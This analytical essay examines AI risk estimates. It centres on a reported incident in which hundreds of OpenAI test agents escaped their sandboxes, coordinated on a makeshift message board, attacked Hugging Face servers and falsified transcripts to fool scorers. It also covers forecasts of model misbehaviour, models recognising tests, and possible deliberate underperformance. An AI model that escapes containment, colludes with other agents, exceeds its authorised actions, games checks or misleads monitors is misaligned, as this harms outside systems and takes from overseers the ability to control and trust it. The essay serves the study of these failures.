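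Thresholds set in advance can help if they aren't changed later. In its August report, Anthropic changed the definition of its threshold for AI systems that automate research and development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November with access to extensive private data, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Both judgements can be true because a warning is supposed to come before the danger. A risk rating can therefore stay low while people disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed.

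What outside reviewers can find depends on their access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. thezvi summarises METR's position in October as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. A review based only on the company's report can find a bad inference but is unlikely to find an intrusion that the company has not read about. For the four incidents, METR has a separate agreement with Anthropic, which initially runs for eight weeks and lets METR read transcripts from outside the period in which the incidents occurred.

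## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion

Anthropic searched its transcripts because of a disclosure OpenAI made on 21 July 2026. Earlier that month, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment it believed was closed. Two weeks before the attack, it had published a long safety assessment of one of the models involved, so outsiders can compare the assessment with what happened.

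### What OpenAI had published by early July

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (26 June 2026) covers three models, the strongest of which is GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rated all three High on cybersecurity, one level below Critical, under its Preparedness Framework for tracking risks of severe harm. A model counts as Critical if it can build working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal.

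To rule out Critical, OpenAI had Sol look for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including web browsers, in campaigns lasting several days. Sol produced credible leads but no complete working attack. OpenAI concluded that the model searched broadly enough but was poor at judging which leads to pursue further. Irregular, a security lab, also tested Sol, which solved 19 of 197 challenges on current off-the-shelf products and none of the nine hardest. Zero out of nine is weak evidence of inability, because by the exact version of the rule of three it is compatible with a success rate of up to 28% on such challenges. A better setup might raise the rate further. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that its evaluations set only a lower bound on the model's capability.

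OpenAI reported that Sol was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to go beyond what users wanted, "though absolute rates remain low". In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it picked three others without asking and killed the processes running on them. OpenAI grades misaligned actions from 0 to 4. It had seen Sol take level 3 actions, which include disabling monitoring systems. It had never seen Sol take a level 4 action, which is one that belongs to a broader misaligned plan. METR had caught Sol cheating so often in its tests that it did not consider its measurement of the model's abilities robust.

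The card's cyber threat model has three scenarios in which human attackers use the AI model: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack on widely used software, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into international banking. None involves OpenAI's own models attacking an outside company during a test. The card also does not cover the model that did most of the damage in July, an internal research model about the size of Sol that OpenAI never meant to release.

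OpenAI published the full *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July and left the cyber rating at High. Agents in the test had first reached the internet the day before, but nobody at the company knew yet.

### What the agents did

The test was ExploitGym, in which a model receives software with a known flaw and must turn the flaw into a working attack. The model proves it has succeeded by retrieving a secret string called a flag. OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer meant to isolate it from the internet and from other agents.

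METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes what happened next. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Some found ways to communicate and to get onto the internet, and about 1,200 used an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between 11 and 13 July, gained full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data.

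Most of the trouble began with tasks the agents could not solve. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR explains that some tasks were impossible because not every known flaw can be turned into a working attack, and the test's creators could not always tell which ones could.

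Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read about the test online and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the search for ready-made solutions. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check and the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

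This detail also raises a question about the June assessment, because the system card describes a judge that makes this check. OpenAI may have run the judge separately for the scores it published. If it did not, some of those scores could include answers that models got by cheating and so overstate the models' skill at the intended task.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted a "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Because the agents' behaviour varied, a reviewer who read only a few transcripts could have badly misjudged it.

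METR had good but limited access. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, and could redact non-public information. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

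The agents tried to falsify their own transcripts to fool the scorer, and METR and OpenAI seem to disagree about whether they succeeded. METR found that they had, on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both can be right if METR was reading a different kind of record. Otherwise, monitors that rely on those logs have a weakness that a model could use for something worse than cheating on a test.

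### The premise without a number

OpenAI was willing to switch off its safeguards because it trusted the isolation. In its August account, OpenAI writes that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox. The agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws, and passing a test for known flaws is limited evidence that there are no others. Ord and colleagues use A for the statement that the argument for safety is sound, and here A included the assumption that the isolation would hold.

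OpenAI does not appear to have published any probability that the isolation would fail, although the isolation was meant to keep unrestrained hacking agents from reaching the rest of the internet. It did report in the June card that its monitoring system caught 81.6% of the cybersecurity cases in a difficult evaluation set. It also forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's conversation turns would break the policy on harassment, a fairly minor harm.

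After the incident, OpenAI found that its production instructions and surrounding software can cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The July test ran without them. If the same factor applied then, an escaped agent was about 100 times more likely to attack, and the isolation would have had to be about 100 times more reliable to keep the overall risk the same.

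Running many agents also raised the risk that at least one would get out. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting out. Among 20,000 independent agents, the chance that at least one gets out is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%, and the expected number of escapes is two. That calculation no longer holds once agents can talk to one another, because the first to find a way out can tell the rest. OpenAI had assumed that it was running many separate small tests, but for estimating the damage they amounted to a single large test.

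A published probability would at least have been easy to contradict, though it might have been no better than the NASA managers' 1 in 100,000. If OpenAI had put the chance of a breach at 1 in 1,000 per round of testing, someone would have had to explain why two had occurred since May.

### Warnings and delays

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report describes signs that the company missed or did not act on. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that could not find a file left a note asking other agents for it. By 26 May, agents had accessed the internet without permission, and around that time an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access.

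A month later, on 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of a shared internal service. A security tool raised an alert the next day. The responders traced the activity to the evaluation and identified the improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The run continued until the agents' heavy activity knocked the service offline on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered how far the compromise went, closed the routes it knew about and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but the agents got out again a day later.

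The June responders had the relevant facts but found an explanation that made them seem tolerable, much as NASA's officials did with the eroded seals. Anthropic's January intrusion was a different kind of failure because no one had read the transcript. OpenAI adds that the leaders in charge of the July response did not understand what the message board was or why it mattered. Some people at the company knew about the precursors, but they did not decide whether to continue.

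Another precursor occurred outside the cyber tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. The company had told it to post some results only to an internal chat. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on a public website, as the benchmark's instructions suggested. OpenAI's pre-release evaluations had not captured such behaviour, so the company paused internal access, added monitoring of whole sessions rather than single actions, and then restored limited access. The post, published on 20 July, reports no serious circumvention by that model since its return. On the same day, OpenAI's security staff connected other models to the Hugging Face attack.

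Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach, who counts 17,613 recorded actions in Hugging Face's report. It disclosed the attack on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company informed law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that Hugging Face had identified an autonomous AI agent system but not the model behind it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

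OpenAI found the answer only because agents from a different internal model took control of one of its research clusters on 19 July and set off an alert. While investigating the alert, OpenAI staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials. The table compares these delays with those for a separate incident involving the Australian Medicare portal.

| Event | Occurred | Discovered | Disclosed to the public |
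|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchange messages during OpenAI's training runs | From 12 May | Late May, by one internal team | By August |
| Agents take over a shared internal service at OpenAI | 26 June | First alert 27 June; extent understood 5 July | By August |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By Hugging Face, no later than 13 July; by OpenAI, 20 July | By Hugging Face, 16 July; by OpenAI, 21 July |
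| Takeover of an OpenAI research cluster | 19 July | 19 July | By August |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September |

OpenAI connected the Hugging Face attack to its own agents a week after the attack ended, and told the public a day later. In the Medicare case, 84 days passed between the event and its disclosure. The Hugging Face disclosure may have come sooner in large part because Hugging Face had already found and announced the intrusion.

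Such delays make a clean record weaker evidence of safety. If incidents happen at a steady rate, the average number of undiscovered incidents equals that rate multiplied by the average delay in discovering them. For example, if two incidents happen each month and each takes three months to discover, about six are undiscovered at any time. A developer that rates its risk in September would then have a reasonably complete record only up to about June.

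### New evidence or new attention?

OpenAI first responded by halting the test and its work with the models involved. On 20 July, it ended the active ExploitGym runs and blocked the test. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, but on 29 July they found one more version still running. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the attack, and of models derived from it.

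OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. The company now requires monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning during training and tests that involve tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, on-call staff had let the activity continue by default.

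OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and called for safety cases before frontier training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for the July test would have had to state isolation as a premise and give reasons to believe it. The observations from late May would then have been direct evidence against a written claim, provided the team that made them was in touch with the people who wrote the safety case. Official inquiries into the developers have also followed.

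With these steps, OpenAI in effect revised its estimate of the risk, since it withdrew permission to train and test that it had given days or weeks before. It is less clear how much the evidence had changed. Someone who knew about the earlier breaches should already have been worried, and a simple calculation with invented figures illustrates how much. Suppose that person starts with two hypotheses. The first, with a probability of 1%, is that capable models tend to break out when they are stuck, so that any large round of training or testing has a 50% chance of a breach. The second, with a probability of 99%, is that breaches are flukes with a 1% chance per round. After one breach, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to about 34%. A second breach raises it to 96%, and a third to 99.9%.

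Knowing of both the May and June breaches, that person would have put the chance of another in the next round at nearly one half, and the July breach would have changed the estimate very little. For a manager who knew of neither, the July breach would have multiplied the probability of the first hypothesis by 34. These figures exaggerate the case somewhat because they treat the breaches as independent. The research agents had trained while an earlier message board was available, and OpenAI thinks that training reinforced their habit of using improvised channels. Even so, OpenAI's main problem in judging whether its models would break out of a test was inattention to evidence it already had.

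The evidence about capability did change after June, when OpenAI reported that its models had been unable to carry out autonomous end-to-end attacks on hardened targets in testing. In its August technical report, OpenAI called the July attack the first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorisation, and counted Hugging Face's systems among the hardened production environments that agents could successfully attack. This does not quite refute Sol's High rating, because the unreleased model drove the attack and Sol played a smaller part. But the June tests had measured what one model could do with its own setup. In the July attack, hundreds of agents with different tasks pooled what they learned and achieved things that METR believes they could not have managed alone.

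OpenAI's second reason for the new safeguards is the expected abilities of its next model, Astra, so the incident does not explain the whole reassessment. Meta and Google have had similar incidents in tests, which makes it less likely that the cause was a fault specific to OpenAI.

OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but it deserves some caution. OpenAI had adjusted the monitoring it used for its review with this incident in mind, and monitors usually do better on the case that shaped them than on the next one. Before the attack, OpenAI already had monitors of this type on many of its training runs and on most internal coding work, but had not switched them on for these tests.

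### What incident records can validate

A single good incident report can disprove an assumption behind a safety estimate. The July attack showed that the sandbox did not contain the agents and that agents with separate tasks would cooperate. A report can also show the order in which safeguards failed and how long people took to notice. Outcome-based estimates need a failure rate, which is much harder to get from such reports.

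About 700 agents out of tens of thousands took part in the attack, which is between 0.7% and 3.5% if the total was between 20,000 and 100,000. But the 700 were using the same message board and following one another's lead, so they are closer to one failure than to 700. A more useful denominator for a failure rate would be the number of comparable rounds of testing, with models this persistent and safeguards this low, which OpenAI has not published.

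The problem is harder for public databases, because their maintainers lack even a rough count of uses and don't know how many incidents they miss. If people use a system N times, incidents occur at a rate of q per use, and a share s of incidents gets reported, a database should contain about N·q·s of them. Suppose it contains 50 incidents from a billion uses. If one incident in ten gets reported, there were about 500, or 0.5 per million uses. If one in a hundred gets reported, there were about 5,000, or 5 per million uses. When the yearly count doubles, the count alone can't show whether use doubled, systems became twice as dangerous, or journalists became twice as likely to report an incident.

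The missing incidents are also a biased sample. Hugging Face had good reason to look for an intruder and to publish what it found. Only OpenAI could have reported the messages that agents left for one another in May, and the public learned of them only because the company was explaining a later attack. A database built from public reports will therefore contain too few of the precursors that stayed inside a developer's systems, which would give the earliest warning.

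Records of this kind are better at exposing gaps in a list of risks. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao et al., 2025) analysed nearly 460,000 model cards from Hugging Face, which are the descriptions that developers publish with their models, and extracted about 3,000 distinct mentions of risk. It compared these with the MIT Risk Repository, which gathers risk categories from research papers, and with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The developers wrote mostly about technical problems such as bias and safety, while the researchers gave more attention to broad effects on society. Both groups paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common in the incident reports.

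That comparison can show that developers overlook a type of harm that is already happening. But if developers warn about a danger and the database has no example of it, the comparison can't show whether the danger is imaginary, is rare, or has occurred without being reported. The comparison also wouldn't have caught OpenAI's omission in June, because a database could hardly have contained many examples of a company's own test agents attacking outsiders before July. The closest examples were in the internal records of OpenAI and Anthropic.

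Those internal records may be very large. Press reports describe tens of thousands of incidents under internal review, but such a total is hard to interpret until the companies say what they counted. An incident could be an actual intrusion or, like nearly all the hits in Anthropic's wider search, just a transcript that an automated filter flagged. To turn the total into an estimate, outsiders would also need the number of runs searched, the share of incidents that reviewers confirmed and some measure of how many the search missed.

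For serious cases, METR also wants independent researchers to determine which models and safeguards were involved, whether agents colluded or tried to deceive people, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, according to The Decoder. It also wants them to trace the behaviour to particular training runs if they can, and to judge whether the developer's remedy addresses the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. The July investigation covered some of this, but the training runs in which the behaviour had first appeared were outside its scope.

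## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour, checked after release

Ordinary ChatGPT use produces enough small failures to calculate a failure rate, which nobody can do from the July attack. OpenAI can therefore forecast how often a new model will misbehave and check the forecast after release, much as banks check their forecasts of trading losses. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports such a check for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The results can show how far, and in which direction, a careful model-based estimate misses, but they cannot test a rating such as Anthropic's "very low" because none of the 20 is a catastrophe.

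### How deployment simulation works

The method starts with real conversations between users and the previous model. Researchers pick user messages at random and delete everything that came after each one. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. For instance, if a user asked GPT-5.2 to check a sum, GPT-5.4 answers the same request, given the same preceding conversation.

An automated auditor searches the new replies for unlisted kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers add any important ones to their list. They then freeze a written grading instruction for each category. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, applies these instructions to the replies, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, the researchers have GPT-5 Thinking apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model.

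In the paper's notation, r(X → Y) is the rate of some misbehaviour when model X continues conversations taken from model Y, and r(X) is the rate when people use X. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was r(5.4 → 5.2), and the researchers checked it against r(5.4). This comparison tests whether the simulation resembles real use, but it doesn't test the graders, because the same graders produce both numbers. If they overlook a certain kind of lie, it will be missing from both the forecast and the outcome, and the forecast will look accurate.

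The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and the rest with GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2. Eleven of the categories cover content such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine cover ways the model can mislead users, such as claiming to have finished work it has not done.

The researchers excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, as well as OpenAI staff, Enterprise customers and developers using the API. They also excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and Codex, the company's coding agent. Someone planning a crime may well prefer a temporary chat. Excluding Codex removes much of the long, independent work with tools that most resembles the settings of the 2026 intrusions.

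### Which forecasts came first?

The results for the earlier models are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the model's release. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected two mistakes that had made their simulation method look better. The table compares the simulation at each stage with two alternatives. The first assumes that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The second is OpenAI's older test, Challenging Prompts, which uses real prompts that had drawn bad replies from earlier models. Each p-value is the probability of a result at least this good for the simulation if it had no real advantage, so small values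 are evidence that it has one.

| Forecasts | Against no change | Against the older test |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release, outcomes unseen | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

A developer deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the forecasts of 6 March, which did not clearly beat either rival. One comparison covered 20 categories and the other nine, so the tests could easily miss a modest advantage and are weak evidence that the simulation had none. But the favourable results against the older test came from forecasts that were not available in time for the decision. Williams and colleagues, who deserve credit for publishing all three stages, say that the final figure of 0.047 should not count as confirmation.

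### Right about direction, less good at rates

The simulation did best at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. The researchers compared it with the older test on nine content categories over three successive releases. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times and the older test 7 times. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports this result as 92% against 54%, but leaves out the comparison with no change.

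The result for the 13 cases needs some caution, because nobody knows before release which rates will change that much. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the older test in 16. Of the five large changes that only the simulation got right, three were in extremism, where the older test had found no unsafe replies from either model and so did not predict a change. Extremist replies are also so rare that the real rates for the earlier models are based on a handful of examples.

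Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is easier than predicting the rate itself, partly because the researchers compared simulated rates for the new and old models. If the simulation gives half the true rate for both, it still predicts the direction correctly. The next table shows some of the final GPT-5.4 forecasts, per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
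|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the new model's rate of lying about tools to within 5%, even though the rate had more than tripled between the two models. Nobody could have predicted that increase from GPT-5.2's record. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts.

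The large errors are more worrying because they were all underestimates. For GPT-5.4, five of the 20 forecasts were too low by more than a factor of two, while none was too high by as much as a factor of 1.5. The published figures for the two earlier releases, which cover the nine content categories, include another five forecasts that were too low by more than a factor of two. These ten errors may share a cause, so they are not ten separate pieces of evidence. In each case, though, a developer using the uncorrected forecast would have expected less than half the rate of misbehaviour that was observed.

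Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation arises because the kinds of misbehaviour that are common or rare in one model stay so in the next. The published GPT-5.4 figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that simply reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

### Why no change was hard to beat

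GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which favoured the assumption of no change. The simulation came closer to the real rate than that assumption did in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less.

The scoring rule matters too. The researchers scored forecasts by how improbable they made the observed counts. If the real rate is θ and the forecast is p, and both are small, the forecast's penalty per reply compared with a perfect forecast is about

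θ·ln(θ/p) − θ + p.

With rates per 100,000, the forecast for calculator hacking missed by a factor of 21 and has a penalty of about 73. The forecast for fabricated facts missed by a factor of only 2.5, but its penalty is about 104 because fabricated facts are much more common. If the simulation had matched the no-change assumption on fabricated facts, its average over all 20 categories would have been better than the no-change assumption's.

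This is a reasonable way to score forecasts of everyday misbehaviour, but it would barely penalise errors about the rarest failures, so a forecaster could have an excellent average score and still be badly wrong about them. If a failure occurs once in 10 million replies and a developer forecasts once in 10 billion, the forecast is too low by a factor of a thousand, but its penalty on the same scale is only about 0.06.

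### The worst miss

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The deception is minor, but it is the only significant new misalignment the researchers know of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. A retrospective simulation of that release showed that the automated auditor would have found the behaviour before release. This is probably the best evidence that the method can reveal problems nobody has thought of.

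The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4's rate of calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the rate rose to 35.2. To explain the largest errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies to conversations that people had actually had with it. Because the model and the conversations now matched those in real use, any remaining gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulated environment. The researchers also compared GPT-5.4's replies in these conversations with its replies in the older ones, to measure how much changes in what users asked had contributed to the errors.

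The environment caused most of the large errors. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated replies with different software from what ChatGPT users get. They did not trace the calculator miss to a particular difference, but the behaviour depends on a tool, so a small change in how the model reaches its tools could plausibly suppress it. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect environment. They say they have since fixed the software problem.

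That is encouraging, but the estimate of 2.5 comes from the same data that revealed the fault. A new set of blind forecasts would test the repair better. Developers can also look for such faults before release by simulating the old model on its own conversations and comparing the result with rates they already know. A mismatch would be reason to distrust the forecast for the new model.

Tools become a bigger obstacle when an agent makes hundreds of calls that read or change outside systems. An unreleased agent tested on live systems may damage them, so Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

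They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to coding agents. They gave a judge model one real and one simulated continuation and had it pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with it, about what guessing would produce. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might do better, though they also strengthened the judge as they went. They used the method to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.5, but the paper does not compare those forecasts with how the model later behaved.

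### When the model recognises a test

Simulation also has the advantage of being harder for models to recognise than most older tests. The researchers showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

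A model may recognise a test when asked without thinking about it unprompted, and may think about it without behaving differently. In 26.8% of cases in one group of alignment tests, GPT-5.2's reasoning stated that the model was being tested, compared with 0.018% in real use. Monitoring models also judged that such thoughts influenced its decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated conversations.

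A simple calculation shows how this can make an estimate too low. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate m when it believes the situation is real and at k·m when it believes it is being tested. If it recognises a share a of the tests, the measured rate is

m·(1 − a + a·k).

If the model recognises 99% of tests as tests and misbehaves a tenth as often in those, the measured rate is about 11% of the true rate, compared with about 96% if it recognises only 5%. The effect on trends may be worse. Suppose one generation of models recognises half the tests and the next recognises 99%, but both behave the same in real use. The measured rate falls by a factor of five, and the developer appears to have made great progress on safety.

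Models seem to be getting better at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell test transcripts from real ones. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest. A model that recognised the tests but hid this would score too low, and Li and colleagues did not test for that.

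Simulated conversations may not stay convincing either. Li and colleagues found that transcripts carry recognisable traces of the model that wrote them. Claude's looked more like real use to every model than GPT's or Gemini's did, even after another model rewrote the last nine messages. In a deployment simulation, the new model always continues a conversation that an older model began. OpenAI's figure of 5.1% comes from GPT-5.2 continuing its own conversations, so it doesn't show whether a newer model would detect the change of author. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next.

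Safety tests can also overestimate misbehaviour. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six OpenAI models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the test measured whether coding agents respect warnings, and the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6–23.5% in real use.

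The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was for. When they guessed correctly that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then told the models different things about the test. Saying only that it was a test made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose raised the success rate substantially, and naming the wrong one lowered it substantially.

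This test overstated misbehaviour, so k in the formula was greater than 1. The test cases were only approximately matched to real ones, and six models from one company are a small sample. But the result rules out a simple correction for evaluation awareness, such as multiplying every test result by the same factor, because the right factor can be above or below one depending on what the model believes. OpenAI adds that models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use. Such a test can therefore help a developer choose between two models even if it gives a poor estimate of how dangerous either one is.

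There is more reason to expect tests of dangerous capabilities to understate risk. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic is concerned a model might underperform on purpose to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. Hsu and Arnesen's agents misread a test they were apparently trying to pass, so the results provide little evidence about models that try to fail.

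### A failure once in 10 million conversations

A simulation can only find failures that occur in the conversations it replays, even if its environment is perfect and the model does not suspect it is being tested. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A million simulated conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing one, while a billion real conversations would contain about 100 such failures.

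The developer would need to simulate about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. OpenAI says its experiments can't practically measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Researchers can try to estimate the frequency of rarer behaviours by replaying more of the risky conversations and correcting for the skewed sample, or by extrapolating statistically from failures they can measure.

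The check after release also cannot rule out behaviours below a certain frequency. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment above about 2.9 per 100,000 replies, and their audit of 700,000 real conversations found none. The check relies on the auditor catching every new behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and the evidence for the auditor's sensitivity is one fairly common example, calculator hacking. A new behaviour just below the threshold could occur about 28,000 times in a billion replies without contradicting the prediction.

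More simulation doesn't help if no existing conversation would trigger the failure. The paper warns about this for models with new abilities or tools. The Hugging Face attack, for example, depended on hundreds of agents sharing a message board during a hacking exercise, a situation that replayed ChatGPT conversations don't contain. OpenAI presents the method as an addition to adversarial testing, not a replacement, which seems right.

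### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders cannot repeat this study because they don't have OpenAI's conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether public conversations could replace them. They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting the collectors publish their conversations. Sheahan and Carroll had recent OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour found by grading those replies with the rates in actual use.

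The public WildChat data gave surprisingly good forecasts for conversations two or three years old. In the main paper's version of the test, which covers GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the rate seen in real use, although the older models in the original conversations did not show this behaviour.

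Judging whether a false statement was a lie depends partly on the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually cannot read. In the main paper, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1 without that reasoning, but the difference was not statistically significant. For concealed uncertainty alone, Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled.

Forecasts from the public data were least accurate for work with tools. In the six categories most closely tied to agents, including lying about tools and calculator hacking, errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. WildChat consists mainly of short chats, and about two thirds of the sample had at most two user messages. The serious incidents of 2026 all involved agents, so outsiders can currently forecast misbehaviour best in the uses with the lowest stakes.

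Sheahan and Carroll also ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 of the conversations and had GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an automated Anthropic tool that stages elaborate scenarios to provoke serious misconduct, and the two rankings agreed almost perfectly. This might mean that tests on ordinary chats can predict severe misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll suggest a more cautious reading, that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect common faults such as overconfidence or poor judgement about refusals, in which case the agreement is no evidence about the tail. They don't claim to know which reading is correct.

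Public conversations let outsiders make forecasts but not check them, because the rates in real use remain private. Sheahan and Carroll could measure how accurate the WildChat forecasts were only because they work at OpenAI. An outsider forecasting for another company's model would have to assume that the errors were similar. Developers could make these checks possible without releasing any conversations by publishing observed rates by category some weeks after each release, together with the graders they used. Outsiders could then register their own forecasts in advance and compare them with the developer's. They would still have to trust the developer's count, unless an auditor with access to the private data repeated it.

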